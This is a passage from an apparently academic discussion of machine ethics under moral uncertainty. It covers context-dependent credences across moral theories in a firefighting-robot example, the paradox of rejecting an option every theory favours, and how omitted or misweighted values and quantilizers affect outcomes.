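Designers can also let a machine divide its credence among moral theories and change the division to suit the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save only one of two rooms. One room holds scarce insulin that could save many people if a military blockade continues, and the other holds an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the insulin, and 0.4 in a rule to rescue people in immediate danger.

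The robot is bad at predicting how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates the left room. This lowers that credence from 0.6 to 0.06, while the credence in the other theory stays at 0.4. After rescaling, the two are 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because the robot can easily predict that going there would save the patient.

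Szabo and Modgil also treat novelty as a factor. They lower the credence in rule-based theories in new situations, because rules often work badly in cases their authors did not foresee. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, would keep out an ambulance. But new situations also make consequences harder to predict, which is a reason to lower the credence in utilitarianism. If both reductions are equally large, the credences end up where they started. The designers have to choose the size of each reduction, and may have no better idea of what it should be than of what w should be.

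Using different credences for different options can also make the robot reject an option that every theory favours. Szabo and Modgil show this with two versions of utilitarianism:

| | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

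Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil prove that such failures can occur with a broad class of methods. They don't think this is necessarily a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of men than of women overall, even though women did better within departments. This happened because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

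The comparison is not convincing, because the overall rates and the departments' rates at Berkeley were answers to different questions, while the robot has only one question to answer and both theories give the same answer. The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, its judgements stay the same, but the left room scores higher, by 1 to 0. The problem goes away if the robot uses the same credences for every option. A flat prior does this automatically, and so does each member of a set of weightings.

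### When a value is left out

Designers who have no idea what weight to give a feature may be tempted to leave it out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which leaving out even one thing people value always leads to catastrophe. The philosopher Neth has objected that this result covers only machines that ignore some values completely, whereas a machine might take account of every value in a simplified way.

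Cross and colleagues show that a machine whose objective includes everything people care about can still go wrong if it trades one value against another at the wrong rate. Such a machine will end up in a state where it cannot increase one value without reducing another. With the wrong weights, this could be the state people like least among all such states. For example, a restaurant's AI system might count both meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. The result shows that harmful weights exist, but it does not show that training is likely to produce them.

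The same thing can happen with an unfamiliar value. Suppose a machine has ten hours, and each hour can produce one familiar unit or two unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar unit is worth w familiar units, where w is between 0.1 and 1. If the designers leave out the unfamiliar value, the machine produces 10 familiar units, although it could have produced the equivalent of 20 if w is 1. If they use the mean of a flat prior, 0.55, two unfamiliar units count as 1.1 familiar ones, so the machine spends all ten hours on unfamiliar units. The result is worth only 2 if w is 0.1. Dividing the hours equally would produce something worth between 6 and 15.

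Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard a machine optimises, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few options. If the machine ranks its plans using the mean weight and picks at random from the better half, it spends 7.5 hours on average on the unfamiliar dimension. The result is then worth 4 on average if w is 0.1 and 17.5 if w is 1, compared with 2 and 20 if the machine always takes the top plan.
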